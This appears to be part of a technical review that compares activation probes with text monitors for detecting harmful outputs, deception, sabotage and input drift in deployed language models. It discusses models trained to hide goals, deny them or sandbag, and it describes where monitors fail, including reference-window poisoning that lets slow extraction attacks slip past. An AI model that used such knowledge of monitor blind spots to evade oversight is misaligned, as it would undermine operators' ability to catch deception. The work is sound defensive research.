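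The last term is the information that the weights add about the label for someone who already has the tokens. If the label is whether a response contains working instructions for a weapon, the term is zero, because the answer depends only on the response and not on which model wrote it. The activations then cannot hold more information about the label than the text does. The term can be positive when the label concerns the model itself, such as whether it believes what it wrote.

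In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied the inequality to BERT, an early language model, and proved that its vectors cannot reveal more about a word's grammatical role than the sentence itself does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, which is a mild assumption, the vectors and the sentence hold the same information. BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech than context-free word vectors did in only five of the eleven languages tested.

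Unlike an ideal reader, a real monitor may fail to extract information that its input contains. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people would have to work to find them. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Activations can help a real monitor by making information easier to extract, or because the policy model has something the text monitor lacks, which could be more text, such as a system prompt or hidden reasoning, or a property of the model itself.

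### Making information easier to extract

A network can make information easier to extract without adding any. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions had a single change that made them invalid. Linear probes on the first few layers had an AUROC of at most 0.60 for telling valid conclusions from invalid ones, compared with about 0.95 by layer 16. The input already contained the premises and the conclusion, so the layers only made the answer readable by a linear probe.

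Simple text baselines did much worse. A measure of word overlap between the premises and the conclusion had an AUROC of 0.759, and a classifier using a general text encoder had 0.642. But the probe did not rely on logic alone. A probe still reached 0.817 without the premises, probably because some of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. The premises mattered most when the altered conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped. In those cases, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

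XSTest pairs harmless questions with harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" In a similar test for harmful requests, Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups of these prompts and tested it on an eighth. Probes on four base models had AUROCs from 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the character counter, the best text-only classifier. The probes scored higher on every group with every model.

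This lead shows that a linear classifier can detect harm more easily from activations than from character counts. It does not show that the text lacks the information, since a person or a competent language model can easily tell the two questions apart by reading them. The character counter had only 450 prompts from which to learn about language, while the policy models had already learned from enormous amounts of text.

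The probes' lead over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench's toxic and harmless prompts. It ranged from 0.20 for the largest model to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, where their 95% intervals overlap. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. So they were partly detecting alarming subject matter, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that Naive Bayes nearly matched probes on familiar data.

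Probes also outperform simple text features in a task unrelated to harm. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) tries to stop AI agents early when they are going to fail. In one shopping environment, a probe saved 4.2 times as much as a monitor based on simple features of the agent's behaviour. Adding those features to the probe gained nothing, so the activations already covered what they measured. A language model reading the full record of the agent's actions would have been a stronger baseline.

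If the benefit comes from easier extraction, the activations don't have to come from the model that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector for hallucinations, which are claims that a model makes up. A second model, the observer, reads the retrieved documents, the question and the finished response, and a linear probe scores the observer's activations. The observer generates no text, and one probe can score responses from any model.

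### Probes and text monitors on the same responses

A fairer test compares probes with language models that read the text. Guan and colleagues trained four probes on one layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a text monitor. They trained the probes and the text monitor on the same 20,000 labelled responses, half of them harmful. They also tested a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard without training it further.

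The 32-billion-parameter model wrote the test responses in reply to two known types of jailbreak. The test set had 346 harmful and 483 safe examples for complete responses, and 346 harmful and 172 safe examples for responses still being written. The last three columns of the table cover this streaming test, and the final one gives the median position of the first alarm as a share of the response's length.

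| Monitor | AUROC, complete response | Harmful responses caught | Safe responses flagged | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29.1% |
| Probe, rolling mean | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

On complete responses, both text monitors beat the best probe. This is unsurprising given the information argument, because a reader can use the prompt and response to judge whether the response is harmful. The fine-tuned monitor is the closest comparison to the probes because it was trained on the same labels. It was a smaller model than the one the probes read, but training could change its processing at many layers. Each probe was a simple classifier on a single layer, so a more flexible probe might narrow the gap.

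On partial responses, the same text monitor missed more than 40% of the harmful ones and raised the most false alarms. An operator who wants to stop responses midway therefore cannot choose a monitor by its AUROC on finished responses.

The gap between Qwen3Guard and the rolling probe in the streaming test was much smaller than it looks in percentages. Qwen3Guard caught 12 more harmful responses than the probe, but it also flagged ten of the 172 safe responses, while the probe flagged three. Guan and colleagues set the streaming thresholds using only 28 safe responses, so each threshold could easily be a little too high or too low. A stricter threshold for Qwen3Guard would have reduced both its false alarms and its detections. Qwen3Guard's clearest advantage is that its first alarm comes early, although the test did not check whether alarms came before the harmful content.

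The rolling probe needs about 4.5 million operations for an average response, and Qwen3Guard needs about 3.4 trillion, roughly 760,000 times as many. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, the policy model, Qwen2.5-32B, needs about 28 trillion operations to process the same text, so Qwen3Guard adds about 12% to the policy model's computation. Whether a small gain in accuracy justifies that addition depends on the volume of traffic and the harm a missed response could do.

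### Text that only one monitor can read

A probe can beat a text monitor simply because the policy model has processed more text than the monitor. Guan and colleagues tested this with 1,250 responses from a Qwen3-4B model that reasons before it answers. They tried to predict whether each answer would be harmful, using the information available before it. For the activation monitors, they replayed the prompt and the reasoning through Qwen2.5-32B.

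| What the monitor received | Best AUROC over all responses | Best AUROC among responses to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt as text | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Activations from the prompt and reasoning | 0.696 | 0.611 |
| Prompt and reasoning as text | 0.672 | 0.798 |

The third row shows that most of the probes' advantage over text monitors in the first two rows came from access to the reasoning, rather than from information found only in the activations. Text monitors that could read the reasoning did about as well as the probes over all responses and better among responses to the same prompt. The same-prompt comparison is harder because a monitor cannot do well just by recognising risky prompts, but only 82 prompts had both safe and harmful responses. The probes also read a different model's activations, and the Qwen3-4B model's own might have been more informative.

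A probe can perform worse than a text monitor even when the probe's input includes more text. In another test with the same reasoning model, Guan and colleagues replayed each prompt, hidden reasoning and answer for the probes, but gave the text monitors only the prompt and answer. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.955 for the fine-tuned text monitor.

*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, similarly gives its probes access to more information than its text classifier. Before the model reasoned, probes predicted its decision only slightly better than a word-count classifier that read the prompt. After the model reasoned, the probes did much better, but the activations they used now depended on the reasoning too, while the classifier still had only the prompt. The experiment shows that reasoning adds information about the decision,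 but a monitor that read the reasoning might also have found that information.

The strongest results for probes so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study of deception with the same complication. It trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model made a statement it believed to be false, then tested them on AI agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, a secret side task such as sabotage. After each tool call, the software added a question like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and tried both "Yes" and "No" as the agent's answer. The alarm score was the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The policy model has to process the added text, so this monitor uses somewhat more compute than a probe that only reads existing activations.

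The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of tests for agents, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the side task onwards than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open-weight model. On SHADE-Arena, the probes had a higher AUROC than the text monitors for two of the three largest agents.

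The text monitors could read the agent's actions and their results, but not its reasoning or system prompt. The researchers had instructed the agent to carry out the side task, so its activations could reflect an instruction that the text monitors presumably never received. A probe that detected only the instruction would not have scored so well, because steps before the sabotage began counted as safe. But information about a secret task makes steps towards it much easier to recognise. An agent that decided on sabotage by itself would have no such instruction for a probe to detect. To measure what the activations add, researchers would need to give a text monitor everything in the agent's context.

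### Facts about the policy model itself

Whether a quiz question will be answered correctly can depend on the model, even when the text is identical. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using activations for the question alone. They compared the model's own activations with those of other models given the same question, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

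Overall, another model's activations usually worked about as well. One reason is that models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This makes sense if factual answers depend on what each model happened to memorise, while the difficulty of a calculation can be detected from any model's activations.

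Whether a statement is a lie can depend on the model in the same way. Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish contextual falsehoods from introspective ones. A contextual falsehood contradicts something in the transcript, such as a tool result, so another reader can catch it. An introspective falsehood contradicts what the model itself believes, and the transcript may contain no sign of this. The training data consisted of contextual falsehoods because researchers can label them without investigating each model's beliefs.

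In the clearest test, two models denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to pursue that goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other model's denial was true. With any written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A text monitor that didn't know which model it was reading would have no basis for distinguishing them. The information came from the weights, so the last term of the inequality is positive in this case.

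Even here, a monitor could get the information without reading activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models that developers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Their probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. They also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913.

Villuri and colleagues found a similar pattern in their logic test. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, so its written answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Yet the gap between its scores for "YES" and "NO" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between "YES" and "NO" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe did better than the scores, with an AUROC of 0.964, but with an 8-billion-parameter model the two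 were almost equal, at 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the scores.

A customer of a closed model may therefore be able to recover some of this information if the provider returns token probabilities. The customer has to ask the policy model itself the extra question, since another model would not have the same hidden goal.

Whether a falsehood is hidden from a text monitor also depends on which facts the monitor has. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions, about which such models are known to make false statements. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled the answers by reading them, so a text monitor with the relevant facts could also detect these falsehoods. The probes would be most useful to an operator whose only text monitors have the same gaps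 on political topics as the policy model.

### When researchers remove the textual clues

In *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* (2025), Boxo, Neelappa and Raval tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Removing textual clues to the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 10 to 30 points on a 100-point scale. So a probe that seems to detect a model's intention may be responding to words that a text monitor could read just as well.

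Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case when they asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted strictly defined correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for activation probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, so the mistakes were easy to see in the text. Labels based on keyword matching made the probes look better than they were, because those labels depended partly on the same visible features.

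These results are compatible with the successful detection of hidden-goal denials, because the studies cover different behaviours and a drop of 10 to 30 points can leave a probe well above chance. A weak result doesn't prove that the activations lack the information. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues had earlier tested seven of the same eight models in the hidden-goal setting and found probes ineffective. The new probes had far more varied training data and could combine many layers and tokens. In the sabotage tests, detection was still improving when the training data ran out, and every type of probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family.

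The probes for hidden goals also have limits. One model was trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers but to behave normally with free users. When it denied this goal to business customers, the probe separated its lies from honest denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When it denied the goal to free users, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. An auditor who tested the model only in conversations with free users could miss the goal.

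Sandbagging was the hardest case. On a model trained to underperform in mathematics, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63, which is consistent with Boxo and colleagues' finding that detection was difficult once the text no longer revealed the behaviour. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had not recognised its own goal until it saw the example. But the example was also a clue in the text, which a text monitor could have read.

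## Which representation shows that the inputs have changed

An operator sets a monitor's threshold on past data, and the threshold may stop working when the traffic changes. Labels that would reveal the problem usually arrive late or never. A drift test needs no labels. It puts a recent window of requests and a trusted reference window in the same representation and calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%, about one in 20 tests on unchanged traffic gives a false alarm.

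### Testing one feature

Suppose 2% of requests are normally in Spanish and the share rises to 3%. In a window of n requests with a usual share of p, chance alone moves the share by about one standard error:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

With 10,000 requests, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, so the rise is about 7 standard errors and almost certainly real. With 100 requests, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the rise from two Spanish requests to three is under 1 standard error, which is not unusual.

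This calculation treats the 2% as exact. If the 2% is estimated from a reference window of 10,000 requests, both shares are uncertain and the rise is about 4.5 standard errors. The formula also assumes that requests are independent. If each user sends ten requests in the same language, 10,000 requests provide only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the rise is 2.3 standard errors instead of the original 7.

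For a feature with many possible values, such as length, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. F(x) is the share of a window with a value of at most x, and the test uses the largest gap between the two windows:

D = max over all x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 50% of reference prompts but only 35% of recent ones have at most 60 characters, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is at least 0.15. To be significant at the 5% level, D has to exceed about 0.19 with 100 prompts in each window, but only about 0.06 with 1,000.

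### Testing many features, many times

An embedding with 1,024 numbers gives the operator 1,024 features to test. At the 5% level, unchanged traffic would produce about 51 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests:

0.05 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00005

The chance of any false alarm then stays at or below 5%, even if the coordinates are related. But a change in one coordinate has to reach about 4.1 standard errors, instead of 2, to trigger an alarm. The Šidák correction uses 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/1,024), which is slightly less strict but requires independent tests.

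Repeating a test produces more false alarms, as adding features does. One test an hour at the 5% level gives more than one false alarm a day on average. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran a KS test repeatedly on 50 streams of unchanged traffic, recorded the highest D in each stream, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. This threshold accounts for the number of tests and the overlap between successive windows, but only for streams of that length and kind. On more varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated.

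### Testing whole vectors

Correcting for 1,024 separate tests can hide a change that moves many coordinates slightly. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all of them together by measuring how similar the vectors are within each window and between the two:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different vectors from the reference window, and y and y′ are different vectors from the recent one. The kernel k measures similarity. It is usually exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and researchers often base σ on the median distance between vectors. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each window and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10.

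To find out whether 0.10 is large, the program mixes the two windows, splits the mixture at random and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If three of those 1,000 splits give 0.10 or more, the p-value is about 0.3%.

A nearest-neighbour test instead looks at which vectors lie next to each other. In Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev's *ASK-NN* (2026), the program pools both windows, finds the k nearest neighbours of each reference vector and counts how many of them are also reference vectors. With n₁ reference vectors among n in total, the count expected without a change is:

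expected count = k × n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1)

With 250 vectors in each window and k = 1, the expected count is about 125. A count of 180 would suggest that the recent vectors have shifted.

The best test depends on the kind of change. Zakharov and colleagues drew artificial samples in 2 to 2,500 dimensions. MMD was better when the average had moved, and ASK-NN was best when the recent vectors were more widely scattered. An older test, which counts same-window neighbours for both windows, missed the wider scatter almost completely. This is probably because, when recent vectors are more scattered in high dimensions, nearly every vector's closest neighbour is a reference vector, so the count rises for the reference window and falls for the recent one.

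By the same reasoning, ASK-NN could miss traffic that becomes more uniform, for example when a script sends thousands of near-identical prompts. The reference vectors' nearest neighbours might then be recent vectors. This would lower the count, but the test flags only high counts. The artificial samples did not include this case.

### Why a change can be obvious in one representation and absent in another

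The language test showed a rise of 7 standard errors because it counted the feature that changed. Suppose an embedding coordinate reflects language only loosely, so that Spanish requests differ from the others by one standard deviation on average. If the share of Spanish requests rises by one percentage point, the coordinate's average moves by 0.01 standard deviations. With 10,000 requests, the standard error of the average is also 0.01 standard deviations, so the change is only 1 standard error. The operator would need a window of about 165,000 requests to reach the corrected threshold of 4.1 standard errors.

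A change in the inputs can also show up in one representation but barely appear in another. If the inputs switch to another language, almost every word changes, but a multilingual encoder's embeddings may barely change. During the tutoring service's exam season, chemistry questions change the word counts and the embeddings, but a guard model's harm score should stay close to zero.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) explains that a shorter representation maps many different inputs to the same values, so the inputs can change while the values stay the same. But when a fixed encoder reads only the text, a shift in its output vectors implies a shift in the text, as *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) points out.

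A change in the policy model's activations or responses is weaker evidence that the inputs have changed, because both also depend on the model's weights and the operator's system prompt. If the operator edits the system prompt, a drift test on either may raise an alarm even though users are sending the same requests as before.

### Comparisons on the same data

*Failing Loudly* was an early systematic comparison of representations for drift tests. Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). They simulated changes such as noise, rotation and the removal of one class, and tested for each change at the 5% significance level. The table shows the share of changes detected by tests that examined one feature at a time, with a Bonferroni correction when the representation had several features.

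| Representation | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 directions of greatest variation | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| 32 outputs of an untrained network | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Classifier's probability for each class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's final choice of class | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The best representation came from a classifier trained on the reference data, so operators who already run a guard model may have a suitable representation available. The classifier's probabilities were much more useful than its final choices. An operator who plans to test for drift should therefore store a monitor's scores as well as its alarms.

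The ranking changed with the test, however. With 1,000 images, MMD detected 61% of changes using the untrained network and 50% using the classifier's probabilities. The image classifier also had ten classes, whereas a harm score is a single number, so inputs can change in more ways without affecting it.

The tests also found that the sixes in the MNIST training set lean slightly further to the right than those in its test set, a difference nobody had simulated. The p-value was about 3 in 10 billion, yet the difference did not harm the classifier. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check a monitor's accuracy, which still requires some labelled examples.

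Rabanser and colleagues left language to future work. The closest equivalent for chatbot traffic is Seegmiller and Preum's *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), which compares samples of 1,000 WildChat prompts collected between April 2023 and May 2024. One of its measures, MAUVE, groups embeddings into clusters and compares how often each sample falls into each cluster. The score is near 1 when the samples are alike and near 0 when they are very different.

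| Samples compared | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Random samples of the whole collection | 0.96 |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later prompts | 0.54 |
| Different places | 0.05 |

MAUVE separated the samples best of the four measures. Overlap in words and phrases separated them less clearly, at 0.49 between user groups compared with 0.57 for random samples. Perplexity stayed close to its random baseline. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that language models are trained on so much text that they predict even new kinds of prompts well.

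These results favour embeddings over two kinds of text statistics, but they don't establish how well a drift test would work. The researchers measured the size of each difference without setting an alarm threshold, so there are no detection or false-alarm rates. Language may also explain part of the gap between places. The study was meant to cover English prompts only, but one of its examples from Paris is in French. In a sample of prompt pairs that the researchers read, later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, so a simple length test might also have detected the change over time.

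Evidence about language model activations is thinner. Vargas and colleagues fed six pretrained models two samples of tweets, one of tweets that had originally contained emoticons and the other of tweets about chosen subjects. They plotted the final layer's activations along the two directions of greatest variation. The samples formed visibly different groups in five of the six models, with some overlap in two of those five. The same change can thus be clearer in one model's activations than in another's. The researchers describe their method as qualitative, and it doesn't produce a p-value or false-alarm rate.

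Zakharov and colleagues also used activations, but to find answers that the supplied documents did not support. They compared the activations of prompt tokens with those of response tokens. ASK-NN had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.78, depending on the model and dataset. The experiment compares two parts of a single exchange, so it provides no evidence about changes in traffic over time.

### Watching a guard's scores or a description of each request

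Leong applied the KS test to the harm scores of four guard models. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 altered ones, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the test raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream with no switch. The next table shows the average number of requests between the switch and the alarm in these successful runs.

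| Guard model | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts in Singlish | Prompts with machine-generated suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 |

Even between two guards' scores, the time needed to detect the same change can differ greatly. The switch to Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, took about three times as long to detect with Llama Guard as with DeBERTa, though Llama Guard was slightly faster for the suffixes.

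The setup made detection easy because every request changed at once and most of the new ones were harmful. In traffic with 100 harmful requests per million, doubling that number would change the distribution of scores by only 0.01 percentage points. A drift test on harm scores is therefore useful only for large changes in how a guard responds to traffic.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft uses to track changes in what users ask for in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. A language model reads each request and fills in 17 categories, including the user's intent, tone and subject area. Software adds four more, such as language and word count. Analysts see only these categories, which protects users' privacy. They can also tell from the categories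 what has changed, whereas a shift in one of 1,024 embedding coordinates is usually hard to interpret.

For each category, ProxyDrift calculates the distance d between its distribution in production and in a test set, then compares d with the average distance after random shuffles of the test set's shares:

alignment = 1 − d / average shuffled distance, with a minimum of 0

If d is 0.15 and the shuffled average is 0.60, the alignment is 0.75. An overall score averages across the categories, giving less weight to those that largely repeat others.

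Levit and colleagues compared a week of production requests for Excel documents with an old hand-made test set, and the overall score was only 0.284. A synthetic set built to match production scored 0.917. The Excel agent's accuracy rating was 4.29 out of 5 on the old set but 3.71 on the matched one.

This is good evidence that written descriptions can reveal a large mismatch, but it comes from comparing a test set with production traffic, not two periods of traffic. The alignment score also doesn't account for window size the way a p-value does, so we can't tell from the published results how small a week-to-week change the system would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm. The system would miss a new kind of request if those requests fell into the existing categories in the usual proportions.

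### Finding a campaign in a window of embeddings

Some attacks are easier to recognise from many queries together than from any single query. In model extraction, someone sends a model many ordinary-looking queries and trains a copy on the answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) embeds each query with a small general-purpose encoder and uses MMD to compare windows of 1,500 queries with past harmless traffic. The threshold is the 95th percentile of MMD values between harmless windows, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

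Across 14 pairings of attack and normal queries, the detector flagged 0.3% of harmless windows. It caught 59% of windows in which 5% of queries were part of an attack, 93.7% when the share was 10%, and all when it was 25% or more. The false-alarm rate was below the expected 5%, probably because the detector averages each new window's score over 20 reference samples, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more.

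Window size affected detection more than the choice of encoder did. In a test on five of the pairings, with attacks making up 5% of traffic, detection rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. Across five encoders, detection at the same attack share ranged from 52% to 72%.

The reference data have to be free of attack queries. When 1% of the reference queries came from the attacker, detection of windows with a 5% attack share fell from about 60% to 31%. When the attacker supplied 5% of the reference queries, the detector flagged 63% of harmless windows and almost none of the windows with a 5% attack share, because those windows now matched the reference. An operator who automatically adds recent traffic to the reference could therefore cause the detector to miss a slow attack.

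The 0.3% false-alarm rate was measured on harmless windows drawn at random from the same datasets as the reference. These windows included no exam seasons, product launches or new groups of users, all of which could raise an alarm. The attack and normal queries also often came from different public datasets, so the detector may have partly picked up differences in style. A 5% share means 75 attack queries in a window of 1,500. At 100 harmful requests per million, a window that size would contain one only about 15% of the time. The method is better suited to campaigns concentrated in a few accounts, whose queries the operator can test separately.

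*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine distance between a prompt that may contain an injected instruction and a clean version of the same prompt. With four encoders fine-tuned on such pairs, the method was 91% to 96% accurate and flagged 1.7% to 5.5% of clean pairs. In use, an operator would need a clean counterpart for each incoming prompt. The software was also designed to flag about half of all pairs, which matched the share of injected pairs in the test. Despite its name, the method does not compare windows of traffic, so the results provide little evidence about whether embeddings can show a gradual change.

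### The missing comparison

No published study compares text statistics, guard embeddings, policy-model activations and responses as inputs to drift tests on the same traffic. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) covers only word weights and two kinds of neural document embedding. Seegmiller and Preum cover text statistics and embeddings. The tweet plots are the only evidence for activations, and there is no comparable test for responses.

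Until someone makes the comparison, an operator can run a test on each representation. With four tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the alarm threshold from about 2 standard errors to 2.5, still well below the 4.1 needed for 1,024 coordinates. The pattern of alarms can also help identify the cause. If the activations and responses change but the text statistics and embeddings do not, the operator should first check for a new model version or system prompt.

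A proper comparison would need months of requests in time order, with the policy model's responses and activations stored for each. WildChat has dates and responses, but the responses came from closed OpenAI models. Replaying the conversations through an open-weight model would record the wrong model's activations. Collecting new data from an open-weight model in actual use would be better.

The researchers would then run the same tests on the same windows in every representation, with thresholds that give equal false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic, including weekends and holidays. They would introduce known changes in subject, language, format and attack share, at sizes from 0.1% to 10% of requests, and record how many requests each test needs to detect them. They would also change only the system prompt, to see which tests raise alarms when users' behavior stays the same. Finally, they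 would label a sample of requests from before and after each change to see which alarms coincide with a loss of accuracy and which are harmless.

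## Which monitors stay accurate after the inputs or the model change

After a drift alarm, an operator still has to find out whether the monitor works on the new traffic. Researchers can estimate this in advance with a leave-one-dataset-out test. They train the monitor on every dataset but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat for each dataset. In ordinary cross-validation, they hold back some prompts from every dataset, so the monitor has always trained on other prompts from the same source.

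### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity compared the two tests on 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, documents or tool results. The probes are linear and read one late layer at the last token of the user's message.

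| Policy model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random safe one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of this rise may come from the calculation, which pools scores from 17 separately trained probes (Fomin merged two of the datasets). A score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets. On one collection of prompt injections, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it had not.

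Results also varied widely between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks planted in tool results, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Reading the last token before the answer raised detection on HarmBench to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set of malicious emails. An operator therefore can't use the average to predict performance on a new source, or fix the variation by reading a different token.

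One likely cause is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so knowing which of those datasets a prompt came from is enough to label it. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from the activations, and it was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. This shortcut can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 percentage points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and benign prompts.

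To keep the probe from relying on information about the source, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset before training the probe. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions hardly changed it. Detection rose by 21 points on the malicious emails and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. The deleted directions evidently also carried some information about harm.

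Six other remedies changed average accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the types of attack, and penalising the system when a second classifier could identify the source. Fomin did not search every setting, so a better-tuned version might improve accuracy more.

### Why false positive rates have to match

Any monitor can catch more attacks if its operator lowers the threshold, so detection rates are only comparable when the monitors flag the same share of safe prompts. With its threshold at 0.9, Fomin's Llama probe caught 64.7% of plainly harmful requests and flagged 3.7% of safe prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% and flagged 3.0%. When the probe also flagged 3.0% of safe prompts, it caught 63.9% of the harmful requests, so matching the monitors made little difference in this case.

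The probe caught fewer jailbreaks than PromptGuard 2, a small text classifier from Meta, when both had the same false positive rate. PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and flagged only 0.4% of safe prompts. The probe caught 20.4% when its threshold was strict enough to match that false positive rate. At the looser 0.9 threshold, it caught 59.5% but also flagged more safe prompts.

| Attack type | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, at the same 3.0% | PromptGuard 2 | Probe, at the same 0.4% |
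|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100.0% | 11.5% |
| Attacks on agents (InjecAgent) | not tested | 87.9% | not tested | 24.3% |

*When Benchmarks Lie* shows that probes catch more indirect attacks than Llama Guard, but not more than PromptGuard, at matched false positive rates. The paper nevertheless lists as a contribution that probes lead the text monitors on both indirect and agentic attacks. The agent test excluded both guards because their input formats have no place for tool definitions. Fomin instead prompted a general Llama-3.1-8B model to judge the same inputs, and it caught 21.5% of the attacks on agents, while the probe caught 94.5% at the same false positive rate of 4.4%.

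That judge's results depend heavily on its prompt. Across four versions, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and the version that caught 93% also flagged 91% of harmless emails in one dataset. The best usable version caught 46%, compared with 68% for the probe at nearly the same false positive rate.

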